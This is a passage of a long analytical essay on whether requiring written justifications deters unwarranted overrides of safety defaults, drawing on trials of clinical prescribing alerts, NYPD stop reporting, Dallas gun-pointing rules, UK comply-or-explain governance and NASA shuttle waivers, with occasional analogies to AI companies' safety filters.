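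The trial also targeted urine tests in older women with no specific symptoms. The share of tested women with no good reason for the test on record fell by 5.5 percentage points more than in the control practices. This figure is harder to interpret because a test counted as unjustified whenever the record lacked a suitable diagnosis code. A doctor could avoid the alert and improve the figure by entering the code, without ordering fewer tests. Urine testing among all older women did fall, by about 1 per 100, so some of the change was real. The researchers found no increase in emergency care for urinary infections.

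A third part of the trial gives a hint of how much of this came from having to give a reason. Doctors who were overtreating diabetes saw similar warnings but did not have to justify anything, and the effect there was only 1.4 per 100. The comparison is loose, though, because changing a patient's long-term medicine is a different decision from ordering a test. Persell and colleagues also cite a trial by Ho and colleagues in which interrupting alerts stated the recommendations with no request for a reason, and did not significantly reduce overuse. However, a similarly plain alert at veterans' clinics in Los Angeles did reduce PSA testing. Persell and colleagues conclude that they can't say which elements of their own alert produced its effect.

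The benefit again faded for PSA tests when the prompts stopped. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that PSA testing rose in the former intervention practices over the following year, while the improvement in urine testing lasted. The difference may be because entering a diagnosis code is an easy habit to keep, whereas resisting a test takes some effort each time.

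*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes the plan for a trial that combines computer predictions of opioid overdose risk with prompts in health record software. The trial finished enrolling its main group of 798 people in May 2025 and should report results by mid-2027.

### Orders that nobody placed

Doctors in Chicago typed poor reasons, yet requiring doctors to type reasons reduced antibiotic prescribing in Boston and Los Angeles. These findings are compatible if the benefit comes from orders that doctors cancelled or never placed. In the antibiotic trial, doctors wrote about 5 prescriptions per 100 visits with the requirement and would have written roughly 12 without it. Someone reading the file would see only those 5, perhaps with poor reasons, and no record of the about 7 that the requirement prevented.

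If this explanation is right, the number of overrides could fall even if nearly everyone who sees the prompt carries on. Clinicians in the opioid trial carried on 88% of the time after an alert, across all four groups, and only 3% opened the list of alternatives. Kraemer and colleagues suspected that most had made up their minds before they entered the order. They also thought the alerts may have stopped some doctors from starting an order at all, which the 88% figure would not capture. But their trial found no clear effect of the justification requirement, so it doesn't show that overrides can fall when most clinicians carry on.

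The overtesting work fits better. When clinicians in Chicago tested an early version of its prompt in 2019, they entered a reason after only 21% of the alerts. After the rest, they left the field empty or cancelled the order. Yet in the full trial, in the same health system, PSA testing fell substantially compared with controls, although the warnings about harms may explain much of the drop.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. Nobody has published both the texts and the effect on decisions for the same group of doctors, and the antibiotic trial and the analysis of texts differ in city, year and type of order. If the requirement mainly deters careless orders, the remaining orders should have better reasons than average. The Chicago texts don't seem to give better reasons, which complicates the explanation, but a busy doctor with a good reason has little incentive to explain it when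 nobody will refuse the order.

A hospital or an AI company could easily test the explanation by counting prompts as well as overrides. The prompt will appear less often if people have started to anticipate the question. If the question instead changes their minds when they see it, the prompt will appear as often as before, but more people will cancel. The antibiotic trial could detect either effect because it measured prescriptions as a share of all relevant visits. An organization that looked only at what happened after each alert would miss the orders people never placed because they anticipated the question, and might scrap a requirement that was working.

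### When the question comes all day

The prompts in these trials were rare. In the opioid trial, 525 clinicians saw a total of 447 recorded alerts in more than a year. In the antibiotic pilot, the 14 clinicians who had to give reasons wrote 25 targeted prescriptions in a year, an average of fewer than two each.

Ordinary prescribing software interrupts far more often. It warns about drugs that may interact, listed allergies, duplicate prescriptions and doses that may not suit the patient's kidneys, and it often requires the doctor to give a reason before continuing. Doctors get used to dismissing these warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In a 2014 study, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 medication alerts in outpatient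 care. Reviewers judged only about half of the overrides they checked to be appropriate.

That average covers a wide range. About 92% of allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of overrides of kidney warnings. A doctor who is nearly always right to dismiss one kind of alert will probably start dismissing all alerts the same way, and the system accepts a stock entry such as "will monitor" for either kind. In the simple model, this is the case where justifications follow a template and nobody reads them, so careless overrides go ahead. Emergency access to patient records can have the same problem.

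The antibiotic prompt differed from these alerts in nearly every respect. It appeared only for acute respiratory infections, most of which are viral, and the researchers turned it off for patients with illnesses that might justify an antibiotic. It had no menu, and leaving the field empty left a visible mark. Because these differences were all present at once, the comparison can't show which of them prevented the boilerplate problem. The narrow trigger is probably important, because people have a reason to keep reading a prompt that is usually right.

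Deciding how often to show the prompt is a harder problem for anyone running such a system. The follow-up studies suggest that the benefit fades when the prompt is removed, but a prompt that appears constantly will wear people down. According to HealthDay, the researchers who ran the overtesting follow-up recommend leaving prompts in place or showing them less often to limit fatigue. The trials so far have compared having the prompt with not having it, so they don't show how often it needs to appear.

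## Police who must write up stops and drawn guns

The antibiotic trials classified prescriptions as unnecessary based on guidelines. Police stops for suspected weapons allow a more direct check, because the officer either finds a weapon or doesn't. If requiring a written justification deters mainly careless stops, the number of stops should fall while the number of weapons found stays about the same.

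### New York's order of March 2013

US law lets an officer briefly detain someone on the street if the officer can point to specific facts that suggest a crime. Lawyers call this a Terry stop, after the 1968 Supreme Court case that allowed it. In this comparison, leaving people alone is the safety default, and each stop overrides it. New York's reported stops grew sevenfold between 2002 and 2011, to nearly 700,000 a year, and many officers said they risked punishment if they reported too few. From 2008 to 2012, nearly 90% of stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons.

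Officers had to give a reason for every stop throughout those years. They filled in a form with tick-boxes and short fields for the suspected crime, other circumstances and the outcome. They were also supposed to write details in a notebook, but they didn't have to hand the notes in. Lawyers suing the city over the stops argued that officers often skipped the notes.

On 4 March 2013, shortly before the trial, those lawyers asked the court to add a written narrative to the form. They had wanted this for ten years and didn't expect to get it. The next day the chief of patrol ordered officers to describe the reasons for each stop in their notebooks and give a supervisor a photocopy of the entry after every shift.

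### Fewer stops, about as many weapons

*Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) examined the roughly 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which officers suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the order, about 35 of every 1,000 such stops found one. It was usually a knife, and about four of the 35 were guns.

The order reached all patrol units at once, so there was no control group. Mummolo instead looked for a sudden change on 5 March, using this model:

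weapon = a + τ × memo + trend(days from 5 March) + error

Here "weapon" is 1 if the stop found a weapon and 0 if it didn't, "memo" is 1 from 5 March onwards, and a is a constant. The trend term allows for gradual change before and after the order, so τ is the jump on the day of the order. Other things also affect how often officers find weapons, but they are unlikely to have changed on that day.

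The share of weapon stops that found a weapon rose from 3.5% by between 1 and 5 percentage points, depending on how the analysis handled trends. The 5-point figure compares the averages before and after the order, so it includes the effect of everything else that happened up to the end of 2015. Allowing for trends gives 1 to 3 points, a safer estimate of the order's effect. That is still a large improvement on 3.5%, although well over nine in ten weapon stops still found no weapon.

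The share rose because officers made fewer stops. The next table uses the 100 days on either side of the order.

| How the model treats trends | Change in weapon stops per day | Change in weapon stops per day that found one |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | −108 | +0.4 |
| Straight lines | −121 | +2.3 |
| Quadratic curves | −109 | −1.1 |
| Cubic curves | −40 (not significant) | +0.7 |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. By a rough calculation, if the 121 stops that disappeared each day in the straight-line version had been as productive as the average stop, officers would have found about four fewer weapons a day. The straight-line estimate is instead an increase of 2.3, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 0.5 to a gain of about 5. So the stops that officers gave up were probably much less productive than average. The cubic estimate is too imprecise to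 support or rule out that conclusion.

This is some of the best evidence that a written justification requirement can prevent the overrides it should, but it has limits. A stop can be lawful and find nothing, so the share of stops that find a weapon doesn't measure how many were lawful. Mummolo found no evidence that the order closed the racial gap in how often stops found weapons. The number of weapons found also fell to low levels in later years. Mummolo couldn't tell whether the order contributed to that, because the city lost the lawsuit in August 2013 and then got a new mayor and police commissioner. Homicides did not jump when the order took effect.

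### Why officers held back

Officers became more selective after the order. Political pressure over stops, which had been building for some time, is a rival explanation. But weapon stops had already dropped sharply in 2012, possibly because supervisors had relaxed their demands, and the share that found a weapon barely changed. Merely feeling free to make fewer stops had not made officers more selective.

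The effect of the lawsuit is harder to separate from the effect of the order. Officers who get an instruction from the chief of patrol just before a trial about street stops have reason to be careful, whatever paperwork comes with it. Some but not all of six officers whom Mummolo interviewed in 2015 described something like this. One recalled thinking, "They're really watching us now." Another said that supervisors used to look at notebook entries only after a complaint or before a court case, and now seemed to be looking for reasons to punish people. Officers still had a strong incentive to make promising stops, because taking a gun off the street earns prestige.

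These accounts suggest that accountability was the mechanism. Effort could also have contributed, since an officer who has to write and photocopy a page will skip the least promising stops first. Six interviews are too few to show how much each mattered.

### Tick-boxes and sentences

The tick-box form didn't restrain officers much, since stops multiplied while they were filling it in. Ticking a box takes a second, and the form supplies the wording, so every reason is boilerplate. A written narrative may work better because it requires the officer to state facts about the particular person, which a supervisor can question.

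But New York already required officers to write a narrative in their notebooks. The order added that a supervisor would receive the text. Many officers may also have started writing proper notes only once they had to submit them, so the order probably increased both how much they wrote and the chance that someone would read it. Mummolo's study can't show what effect a narrative would have if nobody read it, or what would have happened if supervisors had started reviewing the ticked forms every day instead.

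Tick-boxes do make large numbers of records easier to analyse. Mummolo could analyse more than 3 million stops because officers had recorded the suspected crime and the outcome in standard fields. Nobody could have done that with photocopied notebook pages. An AI company would do well to ask for both a few fixed fields that software can count and a sentence or two about the particular case.

### Stops that nobody wrote up

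Officers can also respond to a reporting duty by making stops without reporting them. If officers began hiding unsuccessful stops in March 2013, the records would show fewer stops and a higher success rate even if the stops themselves had not changed.

Mummolo checked whether officers were hiding or relabelling stops. If they had relabelled failed weapon stops, stops for other suspected crimes should have increased, but those fell too. Officers he interviewed said that colleagues in uniform were less likely to hide stops, because a person with a complaint could identify them. The results for uniformed officers, who made about 70% of the stops, were nearly the same as for all officers. Hiding a stop is also riskier than not making it. These arguments are reasonable, but in 2013 there was no independent record to test them against.

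Body cameras now provide a way to check whether officers report their stops. After the city lost the lawsuit, the court appointed a monitor, whose team watches samples of footage, identifies stops and checks whether the officer filed a report. The NYPD Monitor reported in October 2026 that officers had filed no report for 26% of the stops in its 2025 sample. The sample overrepresented some categories of video, and after correcting for that the monitor estimated the citywide figure at 18%, or more than 5,500 stops. The corrected figure had been as high as 40% in 2022. Officers had labelled some of the videos of unreported stops as lesser encounters, much as a doctor might record a cold as sinusitis to avoid a prompt to justify an antibiotic.

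The missing reports seem to be concentrated in specialized units. In a police review of Brooklyn footage from autumn 2024, all but one of the officers who made undocumented stops belonged to these units, according to the NYPD Monitor. Specialized units' stops were also less often lawful in 2025, at 83% compared with 94% for patrol and other officers, according to the monitor's figures in Amsterdam News (2026).

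Hiding stops on this scale could have inflated the 2013 result. If officers had reported every stop before the order and then hid 18% of stops, all of them unsuccessful, the recorded success rate would rise from 3.5% to about 4.3% with no change in the stops themselves. Hiding 40% would raise it to about 5.8%. These increases of 0.8 and 2.3 points cover much of the 1-to-3-point range. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that nobody hid stops before the order and that everyone started at once. The sudden drop and the results for uniformed officers make real restraint the more likely explanation, but the true improvement may be smaller than the recorded one.

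The monitor's findings don't show that the duty to write narratives caused the missing reports, because nobody measured how many were missing under the old form. They do show that the reader officers feared in 2013 is not much of a threat now. The NYPD Monitor (2026) compared supervisors' reviews with its own audits and found that in the third quarter of 2025 supervisors approved nearly all stops, frisks and searches, including unlawful ones. *Monitor's 2025 End of Year Report* (NYPD Monitor, 2026) adds that relying on training without discipline "has proven to be ineffective". In the simple model, L is close to zero when a supervisor approves everything, however carefully the officer has to write.

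A company could check for unreported overrides more easily than New York can, by comparing its forms with an automatic log of when each filter was off. That works only if an override can't also switch off the log.

### Reporting every pointed gun

The second natural experiment began on 1 January 2013, when Dallas started requiring police to document every time they pointed a gun at someone, even if they didn't fire. Shjarback, White and Bishopp (2021), in the journal *Injury Prevention*, compared police shootings in the ten years before the rule with those in the six years after it. Shootings are much harder to hide than pointed guns, so unreported incidents are less of a problem for this comparison.

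The researchers summarized their results in a newspaper article, which Grits for Breakfast's *Why txlege should add point and report* (2021) reposted. Shootings fell from an average of 15.3 a year to 13.0. Among shootings that involved a real or imagined gun, the share in which officers had mistaken a phone or another object for a gun fell from 18% to 4%. Officers were not injured more often.

Chance could easily explain the overall fall in shootings. If shootings happen independently of each other, the yearly averages for a ten-year and a six-year period would typically differ by about 1.9 by chance, and the observed difference is 2.3. The fall in mistaken shootings is more striking, but Dallas police shot at only about 78 people in the six years after the rule, so 4% is at most three cases.

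The timing is a bigger problem. The researchers' statistical model found a significant decline, but it was gradual and began only in late 2015, almost three years after the rule. New York's officers, by contrast, changed their behaviour within a day. A reporting duty might work slowly by changing habits, but the effort of reporting and the fear of an awkward conversation should have had an effect in 2013.

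Dallas made several other changes that could explain a later decline. The rule followed a run of police shootings in 2012. The Dallas Observer's *Dallas Police Chief Announces Policy Shifts After Fallout from James Harper Shooting* reported that the chief then proposed eight measures, including FBI review of every shooting and a team to check dashboard-camera video. The Dallas Police Department's *Use of Force Team Overview* (2014) set out an overhaul of training, with more supervisors and more emphasis on calming confrontations. *Do policy and training changes influence patterns of police use of force?* (Rockwell, Bishopp and Orrick, 2020) describes a large southwestern department that introduced such training and changed its Taser policy in mid-2015. The paper doesn't name the department, but Bishopp worked for the Dallas police. If it was Dallas, those changes came months before shootings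 began to fall.

Departments also tend to adopt these rules after a bad year, when shootings are likely to fall anyway. Phoenix had 44 police shootings in 2018 but only nine in 2019 before its rule began that August, according to Fronteras Desk's *Phoenix Starts Tracking When Police Officers Point Guns At People* (2019). Anyone comparing shootings before and after the rule would have credited it with a fall that had already happened. The Dallas study is less prone to this error because it used a ten-year baseline.

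Evidence from other cities agrees with the Dallas result. In *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, Jennings and Rubado compared US police agencies and found significantly lower rates of gun deaths where officers had to report pointing a gun. In a summary for Good Authority, they write that about 46% of agencies had such a rule in 2013 and that no other policy they examined was significantly associated with death rates. But agencies that choose this rule may already be more careful with guns, and testing many policies gives a fair chance of finding one significant association by luck.

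None of this shows whether officers pointed their guns less often. In *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?*, Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues analysed 1,702 incidents in which Dallas officers drew a gun and didn't fire, but comparing the periods before and after the rule would require similar records from before it. Shjarback and colleagues say they can only speculate about the mechanism. Officers may have drawn less often, or drawn as often but taken more time before firing.

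## Companies that must comply with a code or explain

New York's police supervisors approved nearly every stop they reviewed, so officers had little to fear from writing a poor reason. Companies listed on the UK stock market publish their reasons for departing from the code in their annual reports. The shareholders who judge those reasons have more at stake than the supervisors did, and they can vote against the directors or sell their shares.

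The UK Corporate Governance Code sets out good practices for company boards. For example, a chair should be independent when appointed and should leave after nine years on the board. Companies may depart from provisions like these if they explain why, which is known as "comply or explain". The provisions protect shareholders from bad management, so they are comparable to default AI safeguards, and a departure is comparable to an override.

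The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) writes the Code, and another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), makes the explanation compulsory. Under the FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024), a company must state either that it complied with every relevant provision all year, or which ones it departed from, for how long and why. The rule does not specify how good the reasons must be. Auditors have to review the statement for only seven provisions, which are mostly about audit and internal control and do not cover the chair's independence or tenure.

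Nobody has to approve a departure in advance. In the Code, the FRC tells investors and their advisers, including proxy advisors (firms that recommend how shareholders should vote), to consider explanations thoughtfully and take full account of the company's circumstances. If they do, having to publish explanations should push companies to give better reasons. That would be encouraging for anyone who relies on published reasons for changes to AI safety frameworks.

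### How companies explained their departures

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) examined 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. It checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions of the Code's predecessor, such as having an audit committee and limiting directors' contracts to one year. Companies complied in about 85% of these checks, leaving nearly 1,600 departures.

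The researchers graded each departure as having no explanation, a general one or a specific one. An explanation counted as specific if it contained facts about the company's own circumstances that a reader could verify. The researchers did not ask whether a specific reason made business sense, so their grading was generous.

Of every ten departures from the code, companies typically left about two unexplained, gave a general reason for six and a specific reason for only two. The unexplained departures, 17% of the total, broke the system's only compulsory rule, which was that companies had to explain any departure.

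The quality of explanations varied between provisions. More than 40% of companies without a senior independent director gave a specific reason, compared with 14% of those that departed from the rules on nomination committees, which propose new directors. For three provisions about the make-up of boards and pay committees, departures with no explanation outnumbered those with a specific one. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggested that little would be lost by making two of these provisions compulsory, since almost every company already complied and the rest seldom gave much explanation.

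An organization could apply the same test to its own overrides and forbid any kind for which nobody ever gives a specific reason. But it should ask the people concerned first, because the Chicago doctors' notes suggest that people with good reasons don't always write them down.

Most companies kept the same explanation year after year until they switched to full compliance, and the researchers did not see companies replace general explanations with specific ones before then. The average explanation improved after 2001 only because companies with poor explanations started complying sooner than the others. Most companies that stopped complying with a provision gave no reason. Only one company in the sample gave a specific reason for a new departure that was more than temporary.

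### The same departure explained twice

Two companies in the study gave very different explanations for departing from the same provision. Neither had a senior independent director, a board member other than the chair to whom people can take concerns. In 1999 Reuters wrote that its board "considers such an appointment to be unnecessary at present". In 1998 BBA wrote that three new non-executive directors (directors who don't manage the business) had joined within the past 12 months, and that the board needed time to settle before choosing a senior independent director.

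The Reuters sentence restates the decision without giving a reason, so any company could have published it. An engineer's equivalent would be "filter not needed for this test". A BBA shareholder, by contrast, could check that the three directors had joined and ask a year later whether the board had settled. BBA may still have been making an excuse, but it would no longer apply once the board had settled.

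A long explanation can still be vague. In 2004 the supermarket chain Morrison published several paragraphs conceding that it had no non-executive directors, no audit committee and no formal pay committee, without saying why. It added that the directors were "mindful of the provisions" and regularly reviewed the situation.

The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), its guidance on writing explanations, lists five things that a good one should do:

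- describe the background
- justify the alternative arrangement
- consider the risks and how the company is reducing them
- state whether and when the company will comply
- be clear and persuasive

The FRC uses an explanation from Rolls-Royce as a model. The company had appointed a director to chair its pay committee after she had been a member for five months, instead of the recommended 12. Rolls-Royce reported that she had attended six of the committee's meetings, spent two years managing human resources for 55,000 HSBC staff, and joined her predecessor in consulting shareholders about pay.

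This is far more useful than the Reuters sentence. The FRC credits Rolls-Royce with considering the risks, but the company never mentions anything that could go wrong. Tetlock's experiments predict this one-sidedness in people who write after they have decided.

### Whether shareholders noticed

If shareholders cared about explanations, companies with poor ones should have come under pressure to improve them. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues looked for signs of this pressure in share returns. They compared companies that either complied fully or gave specific reasons with companies that departed from the code and gave general reasons or none. The first group returned 5% a year more on average. The gap exceeded 12% a year among companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio (a company's value in its accounts divided by its stock market value). Companies that departed from the code but gave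 specific reasons did about as well as those that complied.

The researchers concluded that poor explanations were a sign of poor governance and that investors had overlooked this sign. If investors had noticed it, they would have sold shares in the companies that gave poor explanations and bought shares in the others, and the resulting price changes would have narrowed the gap in later returns.

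A gap of 12% a year is too large to take at face value. The period covers a stock market boom and crash, and the researchers did not control for momentum (the tendency of rising shares to keep rising), though they thought it was likely to matter. Well-run companies may also just write better reports, in which case improving the text would not raise returns. And the gap would look similar whether investors ignored explanations or reacted slowly, selling as poor explainers disappointed them. On their own, the returns are therefore weak evidence that shareholders weren't reading closely.

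Companies kept giving stock explanations, which is better evidence that shareholders weren't objecting. Some companies may have satisfied their largest shareholders in private, but the researchers point out that a company with a convincing reason could have printed it at almost no extra cost.

Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions, and shareholders apparently raised no objection while profits were good. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, the company issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Over the following year its shares fell nearly 40% behind the FTSE 100, the index of the UK's largest listed companies. Shareholders put pressure on Morrison only after the company's performance had suffered, and they wanted it to comply with the code rather than give a better explanation. In response, Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March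 2005 and several more by September.

Their inattention is understandable, because a fund may own shares in hundreds of companies. If it studies one company's explanation and presses for a change, every other shareholder benefits without doing any work. Counting departures from the code is much quicker than studying the explanations. The chairman of the publisher Informa complained in 2005 that some shareholder organizations at best ignored explanations and at worst criticized companies for not ticking every box.

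Readers can therefore have power over the writer and a financial interest in the decision without having much reason to read the text.

### The regulator's counts

The FRC reads a sample of annual reports each year, and its early results were poor. *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2021), an earlier edition of its guidance, drew on a random sample of 100 companies. The FRC identified 74 departures from the code and considered only four of the explanations high quality. Sixteen companies had departed from the provision on the chair's independence, and none explained this satisfactorily. One wrote only that it had "fully explained and justified" the matter when it appointed the chair.

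Four out of 74 is about 5%, compared with the roughly 20% that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues had graded as specific. The FRC was looking for a convincing case and the earlier researchers only for a verifiable fact, so the lower figure doesn't show that explanations had become worse.

The next table gives the number of companies in each year's sample that disclosed at least one departure. The figures up to 2025 come from the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), and the latest from its *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). The FRC's verdicts on quality come from its announcements in FRC (2024), FRC (2025) and 2026, and its 2023 verdict from FM magazine's *UK FRC*.

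| Review | Companies disclosing a departure | FRC's verdict on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 | |
| 2023 | 63 | Some boilerplate, some departures unexplained |
| 2024 | 28 | Could still improve |
| 2025 | 25 | Increasingly clear and specific |
| 2026 | 39 | Inconsistent, still need to improve |

Pensions probably account for part of the fall between 2022 and 2025. The 2018 Code introduced a provision that directors' pension contributions should match those of the workforce. At first, most companies in the FRC's sample did not comply, often because of existing contracts. By 2025, only three companies still had to explain why they did not comply.

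The rise to 39 is harder to interpret. It is probably not just chance, because two random samples of 100 from an unchanged population would differ by that much only about one time in 30. But this was the first review under a revised Code, and the first in which the FRC looked separately at smaller companies, which it found departed slightly more often. In March 2026 the FRC publicly encouraged companies to use the Code's flexibility, but annual reports for 2025 were already arriving by then, so this can't explain much of the rise.

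The announcements describe the quality of explanations in words but don't count the good ones, so readers can't tell from them whether companies now do much better than four in 74.

### Deterrence or compliance on paper

The main defence of comply or explain is that it allows warranted departures. A law that applied to every company without exception would have to be lenient enough for the most unusual one. In *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*, Hinks (2015) reports that Sir Win Bischoff, then the FRC's chairman, argued that the option to explain had allowed more demanding standards than hard rules could. The pension provision fits this argument, since companies bound by old contracts could explain their departures until the contracts changed. Most of the nine departures from the audit committee provision in the 2025 review also fit it, since they were temporary and often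 followed board changes.

Bischoff also pointed out that 94% of companies in 2014 complied with all of the Code's provisions or all but one or two. On this view, having to explain may have deterred most departures that lacked a good reason, as it may have done with antibiotic prescriptions.

The 2005 study gives this some support. The share of its companies that departed from at least one of the eight provisions fell from more than 90% to 44% in under six years. Compliance with the one-year limit on directors' contracts rose from 35% to 80%. Companies with poor explanations gave up their departures first, which is also consistent with deterrence, since they presumably had the weakest reasons not to comply. But every company in the study was subject to the Code, so the study had no control group. The collapse of the American companies Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002 also drew attention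 to corporate governance during this period, and companies might have changed their boards anyway.

Critics reply that companies may comply only to avoid explaining, and the regulator now largely agrees. FRC (2026) acknowledges that investors, advisers and companies have become suspicious of departures from the code, so companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better. If shareholders penalize every departure without reading the explanation, the writer's loss (L in the simple model) is as high for BBA as for Reuters, and the requirement deters good departures as well as bad ones.

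Some companies avoid explaining departures by falsely claiming to comply. In its 2021 guidance, the FRC reported that several companies in its sample had departed from provisions without disclosing it, including some that claimed full compliance. One had a chair who had been on the board for more than 20 years, over twice the recommended limit. The 2026 edition repeats the warning. The table counts only disclosed departures, so it understates the true number, and some of the fall since 2022 could be due to companies concealing more of them.

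These two problems need different remedies. The FRC is asking shareholders and proxy advisors to allow for explained departures in their voting policies, so that companies aren't punished for good ones. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues favoured having large investors tell a company in writing when they reject its explanation, so that it learns whether the problem was the departure or the way it was explained. Neither step would catch a company that falsely claims full compliance. Someone has to check the companies that make that claim, just as New York's monitor watches video of stops that have no report.

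## NASA's safety waivers before the Columbia accident

UK companies mostly published a stock sentence about each departure, and few shareholders seem to have read it. NASA's space shuttle programme was much more thorough. Engineers wrote technical reasons for flying with a known weakness, several levels of management reviewed them, and senior officials signed a certificate before each launch. Faults that NASA had accepted in writing still destroyed Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, killing all fourteen people aboard the two shuttles.

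### The critical items list

The safety default was that the failure of one part should not destroy the shuttle. Engineers assessed what would happen if each part failed in the worst conditions. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* sets out the ratings they used. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, and 1R if that could happen only when its backup failed too. Dangerous parts went on a critical items list. A part that did not meet the fail-safe requirement needed a waiver, a formal exemption from that requirement. To support the waiver, engineers wrote a "retention rationale" giving their reasons for keeping the design.

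According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the Shuttle's Critical Items List had grown to 5,396 items. Of these, 4,222 were rated Criticality 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of those (about 77%) had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers, or at least 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years.

NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part, and some parts, such as a wing, cannot have a backup, so the number of waivers doesn't prove carelessness. The age of the waivers is more worrying, because a rationale from the early 1990s could not reflect anything NASA had learned since. An expiry date would at least have required someone to review the old rationales again. The figures don't show how many of them had become wrong.

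Some of the justifications for NASA's waivers were probably weak from the start. In 1988, reviewers examining NASA's risk management after Challenger found that the rationales for retaining risky items seemed biased towards proving the design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it. They found no independent, detailed assessment of these rationales. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found hazard reports that justified a risk with phrases such as "based on experience from previous flights". NASA kept its waivers in a database, but only the most expert users could search it effectively.

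### How falling foam became acceptable

Foam insulation from the shuttle's large external fuel tank caused the Columbia accident. Pieces broke off during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. The original design rules forbade this because the orbiter's heat shield was so fragile that a thumbnail could mark it. NASA used anomaly reports and a hazard report to justify continuing to fly. These were separate from the waivers on the critical items list, so the neglected waivers did not directly cause the accident, but their reasoning was similar to that in the reports.

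When NASA declared an "in-flight anomaly", someone had to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece came off the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near where the external tank was attached to the orbiter. Managers closed the anomaly after technicians repaired the orbiter's tiles. The review documents contained no mention of stopping the foam from coming off.

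After a larger piece of foam came off in 1992, one NASA office closed its anomaly report by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that foam loss was not a safety issue. The damage didn't meet NASA's own definition of an accepted risk, which required that the circumstances be unlikely to recur. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images.

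In October 2002, foam from the same ramp damaged a booster rocket. This time managers did not declare an anomaly. They asked the tank project to find the cause. The deadline fell after the next launch and later slipped past Columbia's flight. On 31 October the tank's project manager, Jerry Smelser, presented a "Rationale for Flight" at the review for the next mission.

| Reason for flying | The Board's response |
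|---|---|
| Nobody had changed the ramp's design or manufacture over many flights | Wrong, the design had changed |
| The workers who made the ramps each had over 20 years' experience | This did not make foam loss less likely |
| The chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before | It was therefore just as high as before |
| Foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights | Past success was standing in for engineering analysis |

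Faure-Grimaud and colleagues would probably have graded the claim about the design as specific, but it was false, and the reviewers accepted it.

NASA's safety office added an estimate of a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. The calculation left out three earlier losses that NASA knew about, and it counted flights without usable pictures as flights without foam loss. The Board put the true rate of loss at about one flight in ten.

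At the review, NASA's head of safety questioned the rationale, and the participants agreed to describe foam more accurately, as an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". They then approved the launch without changing the tank.

NASA managers were also under pressure to keep flying. The agency planned ten flights in under 16 months to reach a space station milestone on 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that date.

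Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam from the ramp hit its left wing about 82 seconds later. During the flight, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team and had attended the October review, asked to see the October rationale and called it "lousy" in an email. On 1 February, hot air entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up.

### The joint that destroyed Challenger

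NASA had accepted the fault in Challenger's booster rockets in much the same way. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the boosters' segments. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, describes the paperwork. In 1980 NASA rated these joints 1R because it assumed the second ring would hold if the first failed. The supporting report cited successful test firings and the joint's similarity to one on the reliable Titan III rocket.

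Later tests showed that pressure could bend the joint open and stop the second ring from sealing. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1 in December 1982. The report justifying the change again cited Titan, this time because its joint had only one O-ring, along with test firings and five flights without leaks. NASA had therefore used much the same evidence to argue first that the joint had a backup and then that it hardly needed one. The comparison with Titan was poor both times because the shuttle's joint was more flexible and had to withstand about a third more pressure.

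Hot gas was also not supposed to erode the joint at all. After a flight in early 1984 damaged several rings, engineers calculated that the next flight could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. Laboratory tests had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Marshall's review board accepted this margin of 0.005 inches and began treating some erosion as acceptable.

In April 1985, the first O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint failed to seal and the second began to erode. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center imposed a launch constraint in July, which was supposed to stop all flights until engineers had fixed the problem or shown that flying with it was safe. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, then filed a waiver for each of the next six flights, including Challenger's last. NASA's rules required project managers, engineers and quality staff to review and approve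 each waiver.

The engineers thought a leak test had missed a faulty ring because the pressure was too low, and they planned to raise it. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, also noted that the erosion of the first ring was "within historical levels". A computer model supported this view, but its data came only from flights and tests that had not ended in disaster.

The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed and destroyed Challenger was between two segments. If managers had enforced the constraint, Challenger would not have launched that day. However, repairing only the nozzle joint would not have removed the fault that killed the crew.

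On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, a Marshall report listed the O-ring problem as closed because Thiokol had filed a plan to improve the seals. Marshall's booster managers later said that closing it was an error and that they hadn't approved it.

### How one acceptance justified the next

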